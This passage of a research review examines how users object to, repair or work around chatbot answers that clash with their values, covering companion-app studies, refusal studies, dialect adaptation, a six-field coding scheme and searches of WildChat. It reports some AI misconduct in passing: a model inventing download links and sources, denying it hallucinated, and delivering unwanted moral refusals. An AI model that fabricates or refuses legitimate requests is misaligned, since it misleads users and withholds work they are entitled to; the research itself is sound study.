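- The researchers assigned the conflicts. Participants hadn't spent months with these companions, and had instructions to resolve a quarrel that somebody else had found hurtful. A user at home could have closed the app after the first insult.
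- Participants decided for themselves when a conflict was over. The researchers suggested four signs: the companion changes its behaviour, apologises and shows respect for the user's values, and the user hasn't had to give up their own. A companion can produce an apology on request, and nobody checked whether the remark came back a week later.
- The researchers paid two dollars per task, which may have encouraged people to persist, or to call a task finished.
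- No comparison group worked without Minion, so the result can't show whether the suggestions helped.

The shares in the table may also reflect which strategies participants were shown. Participants saw only four of the eight each time, so a person who wanted to step out of the role-play often had no suggested reply for doing so. Random selection should have given each strategy roughly equal exposure over the whole week, but Xiao and colleagues didn't adjust for what each person actually saw. They present the figures as a description of this study, not as a measure of preferences. Their list of 12 people who took a hard approach also omits two whom they describe elsewhere as switching from hard to soft.

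In ten of the 16 failures, the participant could not get the companion to give up an extreme position, which in five cases concerned contempt for poor people. In three, the companion's output broke down into repetition during a heated exchange. In two, the platform blocked the companion's replies. In the last, the companion, playing a husband or boyfriend, admitted to cheating, and the participant saw no point in staying with him despite the instructions.

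Participants described disputes over universalism and tradition as the hardest to settle, and those over hobbies and food as easier. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to what users would have to give up in a compromise. Two people can compromise on how many hours to spend on video games, but a user can't partly accept an insult to their sexuality. This explanation is plausible, but the difficulty may also come partly from how the researchers wrote the characters in these scenarios, since a conservative father who gave in at once would have been unconvincing.

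A task took about 23 turns on average, or roughly 12 exchanges, and the longest took 81 turns. Participants said restating the same boundary wore them out. Xiao and colleagues argue that users should not have to do this work when the harm is serious.

### Quieter clashes with research assistants

For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who use chatbots at work to keep a diary of times when a model's answer "didn't quite fit the situation". The participants wrote down what they had asked for, what was wrong with the answer, what they did about it and how it ended. After two weeks, they met in small groups to identify the values at stake.

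The definition was deliberately broad, and many entries describe plain errors such as invented authors, false quotations and code that didn't run. Those belong with the evidence on factual mistakes. A few entries are closer to the mother's case, because the answer could be accurate and still objectionable.

One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Each item may have been real and relevant, but the list treated American history as the default. Another wanted references to the primary literature and compared the answer to a Wikipedia article. A third asked for advice on handling distress in a study of people's lived experience. The model suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would be untrue to the method because it avoided certain experiences. The participant was trying to protect vulnerable people,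 and the model used a principle of the participant's own field to argue against excluding them.

Most participants rewrote the prompt, added examples or told the model which terms to avoid. One used "a bit of angry wording", and another started a new chat so that earlier messages would stop influencing the answers. Some did nothing, including one who did not want to learn prompting tricks. Participants with more technical experience were more willing to keep trying.

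Participants rarely named a value when they wrote back to the model. They mentioned integrity, care and respect later, when asked in the workshop why an answer had bothered them. A prompt such as "include work from outside the United States" looks like an ordinary request for better coverage, so someone reading only the chat would have trouble telling whether the user wanted to fill a gap in the answer or objected to the assumption behind it.

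In the second half of the workshop, participants imagined better ways of responding. One designed a map that would show which countries an answer drew on, with a compass for changing direction. Others considered not using the model a legitimate response, and one proposed a daily limit. These are wishes, formed with the help of the organisers' pictures and prompts, and don't show what participants do in practice. The 12 participants came from the organisers' academic networks, so the diaries are useful for discovering kinds of clash but not for estimating how common they are.

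### When an assistant refuses

A refusal can also clash with a user's values if the user believes the request was legitimate and hears a moral judgement in the answer. Researchers who study refusals mostly ask people to rate them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged five types of response: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection, a partial answer and full compliance.

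Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 exchanges containing correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People liked the correct answers best. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.

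The reasons given for these refusals were missing or conflicting information, not moral objections, and the researchers had avoided questions about politics and religion. The experiment shows that people dislike getting no answer, which must be part of why moral refusals annoy them, but it can't show how being judged adds to that annoyance. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pasch, in which users rated ethical refusals substantially lower than ordinary answers.

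Chat histories are more direct evidence of behaviour. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, donated by 36 undergraduates. When ChatGPT announced a limitation before attempting a task, students' later use fell at least as much as it did after an outright error. Ammari and colleagues suggest that such a refusal leaves the student with nothing to repair. Signs of strain, such as revised prompts and expressions of frustration, also predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT.

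Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would return the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. Ammari and colleagues take this to mean that people find it rewarding when the chatbot fixes a breakdown. Another explanation is that chatbots usually apologise when users complain, and the students who complain may already be the more committed ones. The breakdowns were mostly about coursework and what the system could do, and the models are now several generations old.

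*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that some people using models to write stories also try to get past refusals. None of these studies isolates what people write back when an assistant lectures them. Users might argue, explain their purpose, apologise, or ignore the lecture and ask again, and satisfaction scores can't show which they did.

### Adapting before the clash

Users who expect a poor answer can change how they write or speak before they get one. The best-documented case is speakers of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) cites interview studies in which these speakers switched to mainstream English to get better results from speech recognition and chatbots. They found switching frustrating, and saw it as extra work and a sign that the systems treated them as outsiders.

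In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools. Participants wrote a piece of gossip as if texting their best friend, and ChatGPT then continued the story in what was meant to be the same voice.

Several participants said that when autocorrect changed their slang, they changed it back. One said that such tools weren't built for "Black people isms" like "on fleek", meaning just right. Another reported that a colleague didn't feel comfortable using African American English with ChatGPT, though they texted that way and would have liked the software to recognise it. The same participant avoided AI for anything to do with race, and would not use ChatGPT to plan a lesson on Black history because it might leave out the consequences of events. When people avoid a subject in this way, the logs contain no record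 of their objection because the conversation never takes place.

Matching the user's dialect isn't a simple remedy. One participant gave ChatGPT's continuation an "A for effort". Another called the attempt almost disrespectful and compared it to the way Black characters talked in films from the 1970s. Two others wanted more African American English from the tools. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) tested this more directly by having people answer questions about videos with help from two assistants, one that used standard American English and one that used their own dialect or slang. Speakers of African American English trusted the standard-English assistant more, were more satisfied with it and found it less frustrating. Speakers of queer slang also found the standard assistant less frustrating, but felt more social presence with the one that used their slang. So a user who writes in a dialect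 may want the model to understand it but not to use it in replies.

Other users add information about where they live. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (Khona, 2025) collected 238 prompts from 40 English-speaking professionals in Indian cities, who wrote Indian cultural details into their requests. The prompts don't show whether they added these details because an earlier answer had offended them, because it had been useless in India, or because they expected a problem before getting any answer.

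Tests of models suggest that such details can help. According to *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), models asked without cultural context lean towards Western values, and naming a country moves their answers towards those of people there. Even with optimised prompts, some countries remained difficult for some models. The tests used short survey-style questions in English, which are very different from requests for advice about one's mother.

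Giving a chatbot more information can also backfire. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models gave more guarded answers when a stored profile explicitly stated the user's identity. People from marginalised groups would in effect have had to hide their identity to get answers as good as a White user's. A chatbot that remembers personal details could keep applying this penalty in later chats, even if the user never mentions their identity again. Because the study tested models and not people, it shows that users have a reason to conceal their identity, but not that they do so.

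The user in the example might learn from the clash and begin their next chat by saying that, in their family, parents live with the children. The model would then produce the right plan immediately. The log would contain a clear request and a good answer, but no sign that the user added that detail because of an earlier clash.

### Choosing between interviews, diaries and probes

Minion is a technology probe, a simple working tool that researchers hand out to see how people use it. The evidence on anger shows that interviews, diaries and probes capture different parts of a clash. In the interviews, people talked about hours of arguing and how they felt afterwards, even when they had won. In the diaries, anger appears only as a sharper tone in one follow-up prompt. The probe recorded 73 uses of an angry reply, with the exact words and the companion's answer, but a language model had written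 the replies and participants were responding to somebody else's quarrel.

Suppose three researchers wanted to study the exchange about the mother.

| Method | What it could add | What it would probably miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Interview some months later | The user's reasons, what they thought the model was doing, and the phone call to a sister afterwards | The exact wording, and small irritations the user has forgotten |
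| Diary kept at the time | A mild discomfort that the user never mentioned to the model | Clashes that the user didn't notice or didn't bother to write down |
| Probe with a set scenario | Every message, and how different people respond to the same advice | What is at stake when it is the user's own mother |

Combining the three methods can also offset the weaknesses of each. A researcher could ask people to save a chat on the day an answer bothers them, add two lines about why, and talk it through within the week. The chat would preserve the wording, and the note would help show whether the person objected to the answer's values or wanted better coverage. Asking people to watch for answers that bother them may make them notice more of them, so the study would still need ordinary logs for comparison.

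People who stop using a chatbot are missing from nearly all of this work. Fan and colleagues required at least six months of heavy use, Xiao and colleagues recruited people who already used both companion sites, and Arzberger and colleagues asked for diaries of continuing use. Someone who deleted the app after one insulting answer could not have taken part in any of the three studies. To find out how often value clashes make people quit, researchers would have to recruit former users and ask them why they stopped.

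## Deciding what counts as a repair, a reframing or a workaround

One reader of the exchange about the mother may see a user clarifying a request, while another may see a user defending their family's way of life. A coding scheme is a written set of categories and rules meant to lead both readers to label the same message the same way. Anyone writing one for value clashes must first decide whether objecting to the values in an AI's answer counts as repair.

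### Strict and wide repair

On the strict view, repair deals only with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. Someone who understood an answer and finds it offensive is disagreeing or complaining, not starting a repair. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, applied this view to 411 minutes of video of informal conversation and dropped 51 of the 278 possible cases of a listener starting a repair.

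Kendrick's main test is how the other person responds. In one recording, James says of an absent housemate, "It was much easier with him", and Kerry says "What". James repeats the remark more fully, and Kerry disagrees with it. Kendrick counts the "What" as repair because James treats it as a request to repeat himself. In another recording, Charlotte calls an office building a nice place to work and Liz asks, "what, the concrete jungle". Charlotte says she thinks the place is quite pretty, without confirming or correcting what Liz said. Kendrick leaves this case out because Charlotte takes Liz's question as a disagreement.

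A reviewer of the article argued that such cases are repair too, because they deal with "troubles of acceptability". Kendrick replied that "what?" is useful for approaching a disagreement because it can pass for a hearing problem. If everyone recognised it as disagreement, it would lose that use.

The wide view also has support. *Trying the easiest solution first in other-initiation of repair* (Svennevig, 2008) found that people treat trouble as a problem of hearing before they treat it as one of understanding or acceptability, which puts all three on one scale. *Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have gradually widened the concept of repair to cover anything in a turn that the participants treat as problematic. Objections also come in the same places as other repairs, and they can give the speaker a chance to withdraw, as the hosts'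 silences did on South African radio.

| | Strict repair | Wide repair |
|---|---|---|
| Includes | "No, I meant caring for her at home" | The same message, and "That is wrong, you don't send your mother away" |
| Leaves out | Objections from users who understood the answer | Requests on a new subject, and remarks that treat nothing as a problem |
| Main cost | Misses many value clashes, including the most open ones | Makes counts hard to compare with earlier research, and can merge a vague question with an offensive answer |

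Kendrick's test also works badly with chatbots, because a model may offer a new answer after any kind of complaint. Suppose the user writes, "That is wrong, you don't send your mother away for the sake of a job." Under the test, this message is a repair if the model responds with a plan for living together, but a disagreement if the model defends care homes. The label would depend partly on how the developer had trained the model. Coders should classify the user's message from the user's words and record the model's reply separately.

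Researchers can start without settling the dispute between the strict and wide definitions of repair. If they record what each user did in enough detail, they can count repairs under each definition from the same data and report both counts.

### What existing schemes record

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' messages into five categories. The invented examples below show that each category fits a value clash and a factual complaint equally well.

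| Category | Reacting to a value clash | Reacting to a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "How can I care for my mother in my own home?" | "Which care homes near me are open this year?" |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, in our family parents live with the children" | "No, that home closed in 2019" |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | "That's wrong" |
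| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure my job should come first?" | "Are you sure it's still open?" |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you, that's how we do things" | "Thank you, that's the right address" |

None of the categories records whether a value was at stake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted categories that a coder could assign directly from the text with little interpretation. That aim is sensible, but it rules out the judgement needed to study value clashes. An earlier scheme also had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on, which would include those who let an offensive answer pass. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because it contains no feedback.

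One of the researchers labelled the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing chats that were not in English, offensive or unsettling left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback. Rephrasing was the most common type (37), followed by asking for clarification (24), pointing out an error with a correction (18) or without one (13), and positive feedback (9). Removing the offensive chats may also have removed some value clashes.

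*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that covers messages from both users and models. Grounding is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other.

- Addressing acts respond to a failure of understanding. A speaker can reformulate the request, repair the misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") or restart the conversation.
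- Disambiguating acts reduce the risk of a misunderstanding. They include asking for clarification and overresponding, which means giving more than the other person asked for.
- Advancing acts signal understanding. They include acknowledgements, follow-up requests and any other fitting next turn.

Shaikh and colleagues classify expressing an opinion, including disagreement, as a "next turn", so "That is wrong, you don't send your mother away" would count as successful grounding. On the strict view this is correct, because the user has understood the advice. But anyone who used the rate of addressing acts to measure dissatisfaction would miss the objection.

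In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme, the same sentence would count as pointing out an error. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) matched the two schemes in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and did not class next turns as feedback. A researcher who used that mapping to convert grounding labels into feedback labels would not count the objection as feedback.

*The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* treats repair more broadly, based on 21 chats from various kinds of work. Its taxonomy has six types of repair initiator: errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and contextualization. It also has six ways of classifying trouble, three of specifying it and seven of managing it, and three kinds of repair process (incremental, grounding and validating). Users' practices ranged from factual corrections and changes of style to "strategic reframings".

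A moral objection would probably count as a dissatisfaction, but a complaint about dull prose might too. The list of initiators also mixes problems, such as errors, with responses to them, such as apologising, so two coders could reasonably label the same message differently. The 21 chats are useful for identifying kinds of move but too few to show how common each one is.

Dingemanse, Kendrick and Enfield (2016), in *A coding scheme for other-initiated repair across languages*, avoid this mixing by using separate questions. Coders first record whether a turn starts a repair, then what else it does, such as expressing surprise, disagreeing or joking. Researchers developed the scheme while comparing 12 languages, and two of its rules suit chat logs well. Coders include doubtful cases when collecting data, since excluding a case later is easier than searching for it again. When coding, they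 enter "can't tell" if nothing in the interaction supports an answer.

### A scheme with six fields

The scheme proposed here applies the same principle to value clashes. Coders fill in one row for each user message after the AI's first answer, and add a second row if the message reacts to two separate things.

| Field | What the coder records | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble source | The words the user is reacting to | A quotation from the model's answer or the user's own earlier message; none; can't tell |
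| Type of clash | Whether the user treats the answer as (a) against something they hold important, (b) factually wrong, (c) a misreading of the request, (d) incomplete or badly done | Yes, no or can't tell for each |
| Evidence | The user's words that support a "yes" to (a) | Stated, implied or none, with a quotation |
| Move | What the user does | Object; ask for an account; ask what the answer means; repair their own request; restate it; reframe; work around; continue |
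| Directness | How openly the user finds fault | Hint; contrast; open objection; not applicable |
| Outcome | What the model does next, and what the user does after that | Model: revises, defends, only apologises, refuses, other. User: accepts, objects again, changes the subject, other, log ends |

Coders need to give four separate answers for the type of clash because one remark can be both a correction and a reproach. With a single list, they would have to pick one.

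The evidence field keeps coders from recording their own reactions. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, describes the "next-turn proof procedure", in which analysts support their reading of a turn by looking at how the other party understood it in the next one. For a model's answer, the next turn is the user's reply. Coders mark evidence as stated if the user names a value or calls the answer objectionable ("that's disrespectful to my mother"), and as implied if the user mocks the answer or contrasts it with their own way of doing things. Researchers can then report results with and without the implied cases.

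Coders will need rules for telling some of the moves apart.

- **Repairing or restating.** A user who repairs their request refers back to what went before, with "no", "I meant" or a contrast with the answer. A user who restates it asks again as if the answer had never come.
- **Repairing or reframing.** Coders can try putting "I meant" in front of the new material. "I meant care at home" could describe what the user wanted from the start, so it is a repair. "I meant you're a nurse who specialises in home care" could not, because the user is giving the model a new role. That is a reframing.
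- **Reframing or working around.** A reframing gives the model new terms to answer under, while a workaround gets a result without settling the clash with the model. Among the companion users' strategies, changing a character's settings is a reframing and regenerating a reply is a workaround.

If the messages simply stop, coders should enter "log ends" and not assume that the user left in protest.

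Some messages will contain more than one move. Liu and colleagues found that 5 of 443 user messages fitted more than one feedback category, and they used a fixed order of priority to choose one label. People coding value clashes could give objections the highest priority and record the second move in a separate column.

Strict repair covers the rows where users fix their own request or ask what the answer means. Wide repair also includes the rows where they object or ask the AI to account for its answer. As in the strict definition, Kendrick treats "why?" as a request for an account and not as repair.

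### Four cases

The original exchange is the first case, and the other three are invented variations.

In the silent rephrasing, the user reads the care-home advice and types only, "How do I set up care for my mother in my own house?" In the joke, the user writes, "Lovely. Shall I pack her bag now or wait until she's asleep?" The model gives packing tips, and the user replies, "Seriously, she's staying with us." In the role-play, a companion chatbot playing a stern grandfather says that only a bad child would consider a care home. The user, playing the grandchild, writes, "How dare you! I gave up everything for her." The grandfather stands by the remark, and the role-play continues.

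| Field | Original exchange | Silent rephrasing | Joke | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble source | The advice to put career first and choose a care home | Can't tell | The care-home advice | "A bad child" |
| Against the user's values? | Yes | Can't tell | Yes | Can't tell |
| Misread request? | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell | No |
| Evidence | Implied: "in our family" | None | Implied: the joke and "Seriously" | None outside the story |
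| Move | Repair own request | Restate | Object | Object |
| Directness | Contrast | Not applicable | Hint | Open objection |
| Outcome | Model revises; log ends | Model revises; log ends | Other (packing tips); user objects again | Model defends; user continues the story |

Even in the original exchange, a cautious coder might enter "can't tell" for values. But the words "in our family" present living together as the way the family does things, not just as a detail about where the mother will sleep. If coders mark this evidence as implied, researchers can check whether their results depend on cases like this one.

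When a user rephrases a request without saying why, coders should enter "can't tell", even if the user was deeply offended. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that explaining why a model was wrong is hard, so a missing reason doesn't mean that the user had none. Notes from a user's diary belong in a separate column, and coders should finish coding the chat before reading them.

In Kendrick's recordings, the other person's response normally shows whether a question is a joke. Liz says she would have worn something better had she known there would be a camera, and Charlotte asks, "What, like a ball gown". Liz just laughs, so Kendrick counts the question as a tease. In another recording, Shannon says that some board-game pieces look like Mars Bars and Rachel asks, "Fried ones?" Shannon says "Yep" and then laughs, so Kendrick counts that question as both a repair and a joke. When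 a model answers with packing tips, its response doesn't show whether the user was joking, so coders have to rely on the user's later messages. If the user had followed the joke with "OK, which homes are good?", the evidence for a value clash would be much weaker.

In the role-play, the anger may be the character's and not the user's. Xiao and colleagues could rely on users' own descriptions of their quarrels, but a log doesn't include these, so coders should look for a step outside the story, such as a note in brackets or an edit to the character's settings. If the user adds, "(Out of character: please stop, this is upsetting)", that message gets its own row, with a "yes" for values and stated evidence.

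### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose coders A and B read the same 100 messages and record, for each message, whether the user treats the AI's answer as against the user's values.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The coders agree on 15 + 70 = 85 of the 100 messages, so their observed agreement is 0.85. If they had labelled messages at random but kept their own rates of "yes", both would say "yes" to 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the messages and "no" to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Their expected agreement is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65.

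kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the conventional bands that Healey and colleagues quote, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories, and value clashes may well be rare in ordinary logs. Suppose two coders read 100 messages. They both label the same 2 as clashes, each labels 4 more that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 90 are not clashes. They agree on 92 per cent of the messages, but kappa is only about 0.29. The percentage alone would not show that they disagreed on 8 of the 10 messages that at least one of them labelled a clash.

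The agreement between coders in Liu and colleagues' study is a useful benchmark. Two of the researchers labelled about 54 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on all six labels (five feedback categories and no feedback). Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached 0.65 on whether feedback was present. When both of their coders found feedback, they chose the same category 79 per cent of the time.

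Coders of value clashes will probably agree less at first, because they also have to judge what mattered to the user. Healey and colleagues note that a repair's function is harder to code reliably than its form. A kappa near 0.60 on the values question would be a respectable start, while one near 0.30 would mean the rules need rewriting. The separate fields in the scheme by Dingemanse and colleagues are a sound design, but Healey and colleagues list no reported agreement figure for it to use as a benchmark.

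The timing of the calculation also matters. Shaikh and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.71, but they calculated it after their three coders had discussed their disagreements and relabelled the messages. Agreement measured before any discussion better indicates whether two newcomers could apply the written rules. Coders can then discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and test them on fresh messages. They should do this before handing the task to a language model, because Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, found only weak alignment between such models and human coders.

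### Common coding errors

Most coding errors leave a pattern that researchers can look for in the completed rows.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Recording the coder's own offence | The evidence field quotes the model's answer, or is empty |
| Coding the subject of the chat | Nearly every message about religion or family gets a "yes" for values, including neutral follow-ups |
| Letting the model's apology decide | Labels change when coders can't see the model's reply |
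| Reading every "no" as an objection | Messages with "No, I meant" have "object" as the move |
| Taking sarcasm literally | The coder enters "continue", but the user's next message is an open complaint |
| Treating a character's anger as the user's | Role-play rows have a "yes" for values with no evidence from outside the story |
| Mistaking a new request for a complaint | Disagreements cluster between "continue" and "ask what the answer means" |
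| Using "can't tell" to avoid hard decisions | One coder uses it far more often than the other, or kappa rises sharply when researchers drop those rows |

New requests are hard to classify in existing schemes too. Shaikh and colleagues' coders disagreed early on mainly about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. In one chat that Don-Yehiya and colleagues discuss, a user asks how the model works, gets a general answer, and then asks, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Their software labelled this a request for clarification, but the human coder had read it as a new request. Both readings are defensible, so a scheme needs a rule for such cases. One such rule would be that a question counts as clarification only if the earlier answer should already have covered it.

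Two coders can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if both miss a sarcastic remark. An earlier protocol by Healey and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.76, but when they tested it on 76 published examples of repair, its labels matched the experts' analyses only about 75 per cent of the time. No comparable set of expert analyses exists for value clashes. Researchers could instead ask some users soon after a chat what bothered them, and compare their answers with the coders' labels.

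## Finding these moves in chat logs

Most messages to a chatbot don't involve a value clash. To apply a coding scheme to more exchanges like the one about the mother, researchers have to pick them out from millions of requests for stories, code and homework help. Two large public collections of chats make this possible, but the best-documented searches of them looked for factual errors or general dissatisfaction.

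### Two public collections

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to anyone who let them publish the conversation. Users didn't need an account. They first accepted an agreement about collecting and sharing data, then confirmed in a second window that they agreed to publication.

The chats in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* come from a website where visitors could try out one language model or two side by side (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use, so it is less certain than with WildChat that they realised strangers might read their chats.

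| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Different IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76% of conversations) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, with about half the conversations on one, Vicuna-13B |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
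| Details stored with the text | Time, country and state, browser details, hashed IP address | Conversation number, model, language, moderation labels |

An IP address identifies an internet connection. Hashing turns each address into a scrambled code that is always the same for that address, so researchers can link chats from one connection without seeing the address. The number of addresses is only a rough count of people, because some users' addresses changed, even in the middle of a conversation.

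Neither collection is a representative sample of chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues ran their service on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and think most of their users had links to IT. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, and that heavy users are especially prominent. Most users of the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, so *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions. Someone testing a model may provoke an offensive answer on purpose, and their objection may be part of the test.

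The models are also old. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end. It used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation. Neither collection comes from a companion app, although most of the direct evidence on value clashes does.

WildChat's location data might help with questions about family duty, which people in different countries may see differently. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the country field to select 37,845 conversations. But the field only shows where the user connected from, not where they grew up or what their family believes.

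Users can react to an answer only in their second or later messages, which leaves much less of both collections to search. WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations contain 2,639,415 exchanges, so about 1.6 million user messages come after an answer. The English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M has 1,498,473 user messages in 777,453 conversations, which leaves about 721,000. In roughly 59 per cent of WildChat conversations, the user sent one message and did not reply to the answer. Some of these users will have got what they needed, and others may have left because the answer offended them.

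### Searching for complaints and for apologies

Erdal's study of users who pursue factual errors is the most fully documented search of WildChat for trouble between users and a model. Erdal wanted conversations in which the user objected to an error in the model's answer and objected again after the model responded. Before searching, Erdal narrowed the collection in four steps.

| Conversations kept | Number left |
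|---|---|
| All in the version Erdal used | 990,372 |
| At least six messages, counting the model's | 259,562 |
| In English | 130,893 |
| No blocks of computer code in the answers | 111,161 |
| No more than 20% of messages flagged as toxic | 97,729 |

The first search looked for users' messages that signaled trouble, either by beginning with a word such as "no", "but", "well", "actually" or "wait", or by having a word such as "wrong", "incorrect", "mistake" or "confused" in the first sentence. It produced 13,055 matches in 7,646 conversations. Erdal read several hundred, chosen at random, and found four suitable conversations. Erdal found a fifth by chance while browsing.

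In those five conversations, the model nearly always apologised when the user pointed out an error. Erdal therefore ran a second search for two consecutive model answers that each had "apolog" in the first 50 words. This search used stricter filters, including a minimum of eight messages, and covered 45,467 conversations. Erdal read 161 of the 1,937 stretches of conversation it found and identified 19 more suitable conversations, bringing the total to 24.

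About 12 per cent of the stretches Erdal read in the second search were suitable, compared with around one per cent of the matches in the first. Two apologies in a row from the AI are good evidence that a user kept objecting, whatever words the user chose. But Erdal left most matches from both searches unread, so the collection of 24 can't be used to estimate how often users pursue errors.

Both searches would miss many value clashes. The phrase search can be tried on invented replies to the care-home advice.

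| User's message | Match? | Value clash? |
|---|---|---|
| "That is wrong, you don't send your mother away for the sake of a job." | Yes | Yes |
| "No, I meant caring for her at home." | Yes | Can't tell |
| "Well, which of those homes has a garden?" | Yes | No |
| "In our family parents live with the children. Can you plan for that?" | No | Yes, implied |
| "That's disrespectful to my mother." | No | Yes |
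| "Lovely. Shall I pack her bag now or wait until she's asleep?" | No | Yes, implied |

The apology search would miss the original exchange about the mother because the user objects only once and the model then writes a suitable plan. The search works best for clashes the model handles badly. It also depends on the 2023 and 2024 models' habit of apologizing, so researchers would have to check how a newer model usually responds to complaints before relying on the search.

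Filters can also remove clashes. Erdal excluded toxic conversations to avoid material such as erotic role-play, and in the second search required the user's messages to be non-toxic because apologies to toxic messages were often refusals. These choices make sense for a study of factual errors, but in a study of value clashes they could remove users who swore at an insulting answer, quoted a slur to object to it, or resented a refusal. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also excluded WildChat conversations with an immediate refusal and nothing of substance. Most of those refusals apparently came from invalid input, but the rule would also drop a user who left after a moral lecture.

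### Four ways of pursuing an error

Erdal analysed six of the 24 conversations closely and described four practices in them. All six began with factual errors.

| Practice | Erdal's term | Example | Conversations (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging a claim | Counterinforming | "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" | 3 |
| Asking for something one already knows | Known answer request | "give me the lyrics" | 2 |
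| Proposing an explanation for the model to confirm | Ascriptive B-event question | "did you hallucinate?" | 2 |
| Complaining | Direct complaint | "Dick move dude" | 2 |

Challenges range from gentle to blunt. The user who asked about 8758 was correcting an asteroid's catalogue number, but phrased it as a question. Another user quoted a hymn, and the model named the wrong one. The user replied "thats not the right song" and, after a second wrong guess, "thats wrong", without giving the title. After a third wrong guess, the user gave the title in capital letters. Erdal interprets withholding the title as a way of holding the model responsible for working out the answer.

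The longest series of challenges concerned a Canadian court case in which a woman known as Nancy B. won the right to have her respirator disconnected. The model first described her as a woman whom doctors had sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got much the same answer, and asked again in a new chat 29 seconds later. This time the model described a 17-year-old whose parents refused blood transfusions. The user said the case was about withdrawing medical care, and the model apologised and described a woman in a vegetative state. When the user replied that the woman had made the choice herself, the model apologised again and described her as being in a coma. The user then pasted in about 175 words from a published account, which the model paraphrased.

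The same user later asked for a paragraph on the moral complexity of the case. The model wrote that the parents had disagreed with the decision, which contradicted the pasted text. This time the user didn't object, but asked for a version that didn't mention the family. Anyone searching for corrections would miss this request, although it dealt with the same error as before.

When users ask for something they already know, the request can work as a test. The hymn user asked for lyrics after the model had described what they were about, then judged the model's versions wrong. In another chat, a user looking for ancient Greek texts about laurel crowns opened a page the model had cited and couldn't find the quoted line. The user then asked for the full text of that section, received more invented text, and left without comment.

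When users propose an explanation for what went wrong, they ask the model to confirm it. The asteroid user asked whether the model had hallucinated, meaning made something up. The model said it hadn't, and the user disputed this for several messages before returning to the asteroid. The user evidently knew that chatbots make errors but still questioned this one about its reasons. Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for a chatbot that people treat both as a faulty tool and as somebody who should explain themselves.

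The complaints show how an error can become a moral matter. The user who wanted links for a laptop complained that the chatbot was no help, as someone might complain about a tool. In the other conversation, a user who had received several broken download links asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The model said they were and apologised for misleading the user, who then objected to the dishonesty, replying, "Dick move dude". A coder using the six fields would mark the links as factually wrong and the deception as conflicting with something important to the user.

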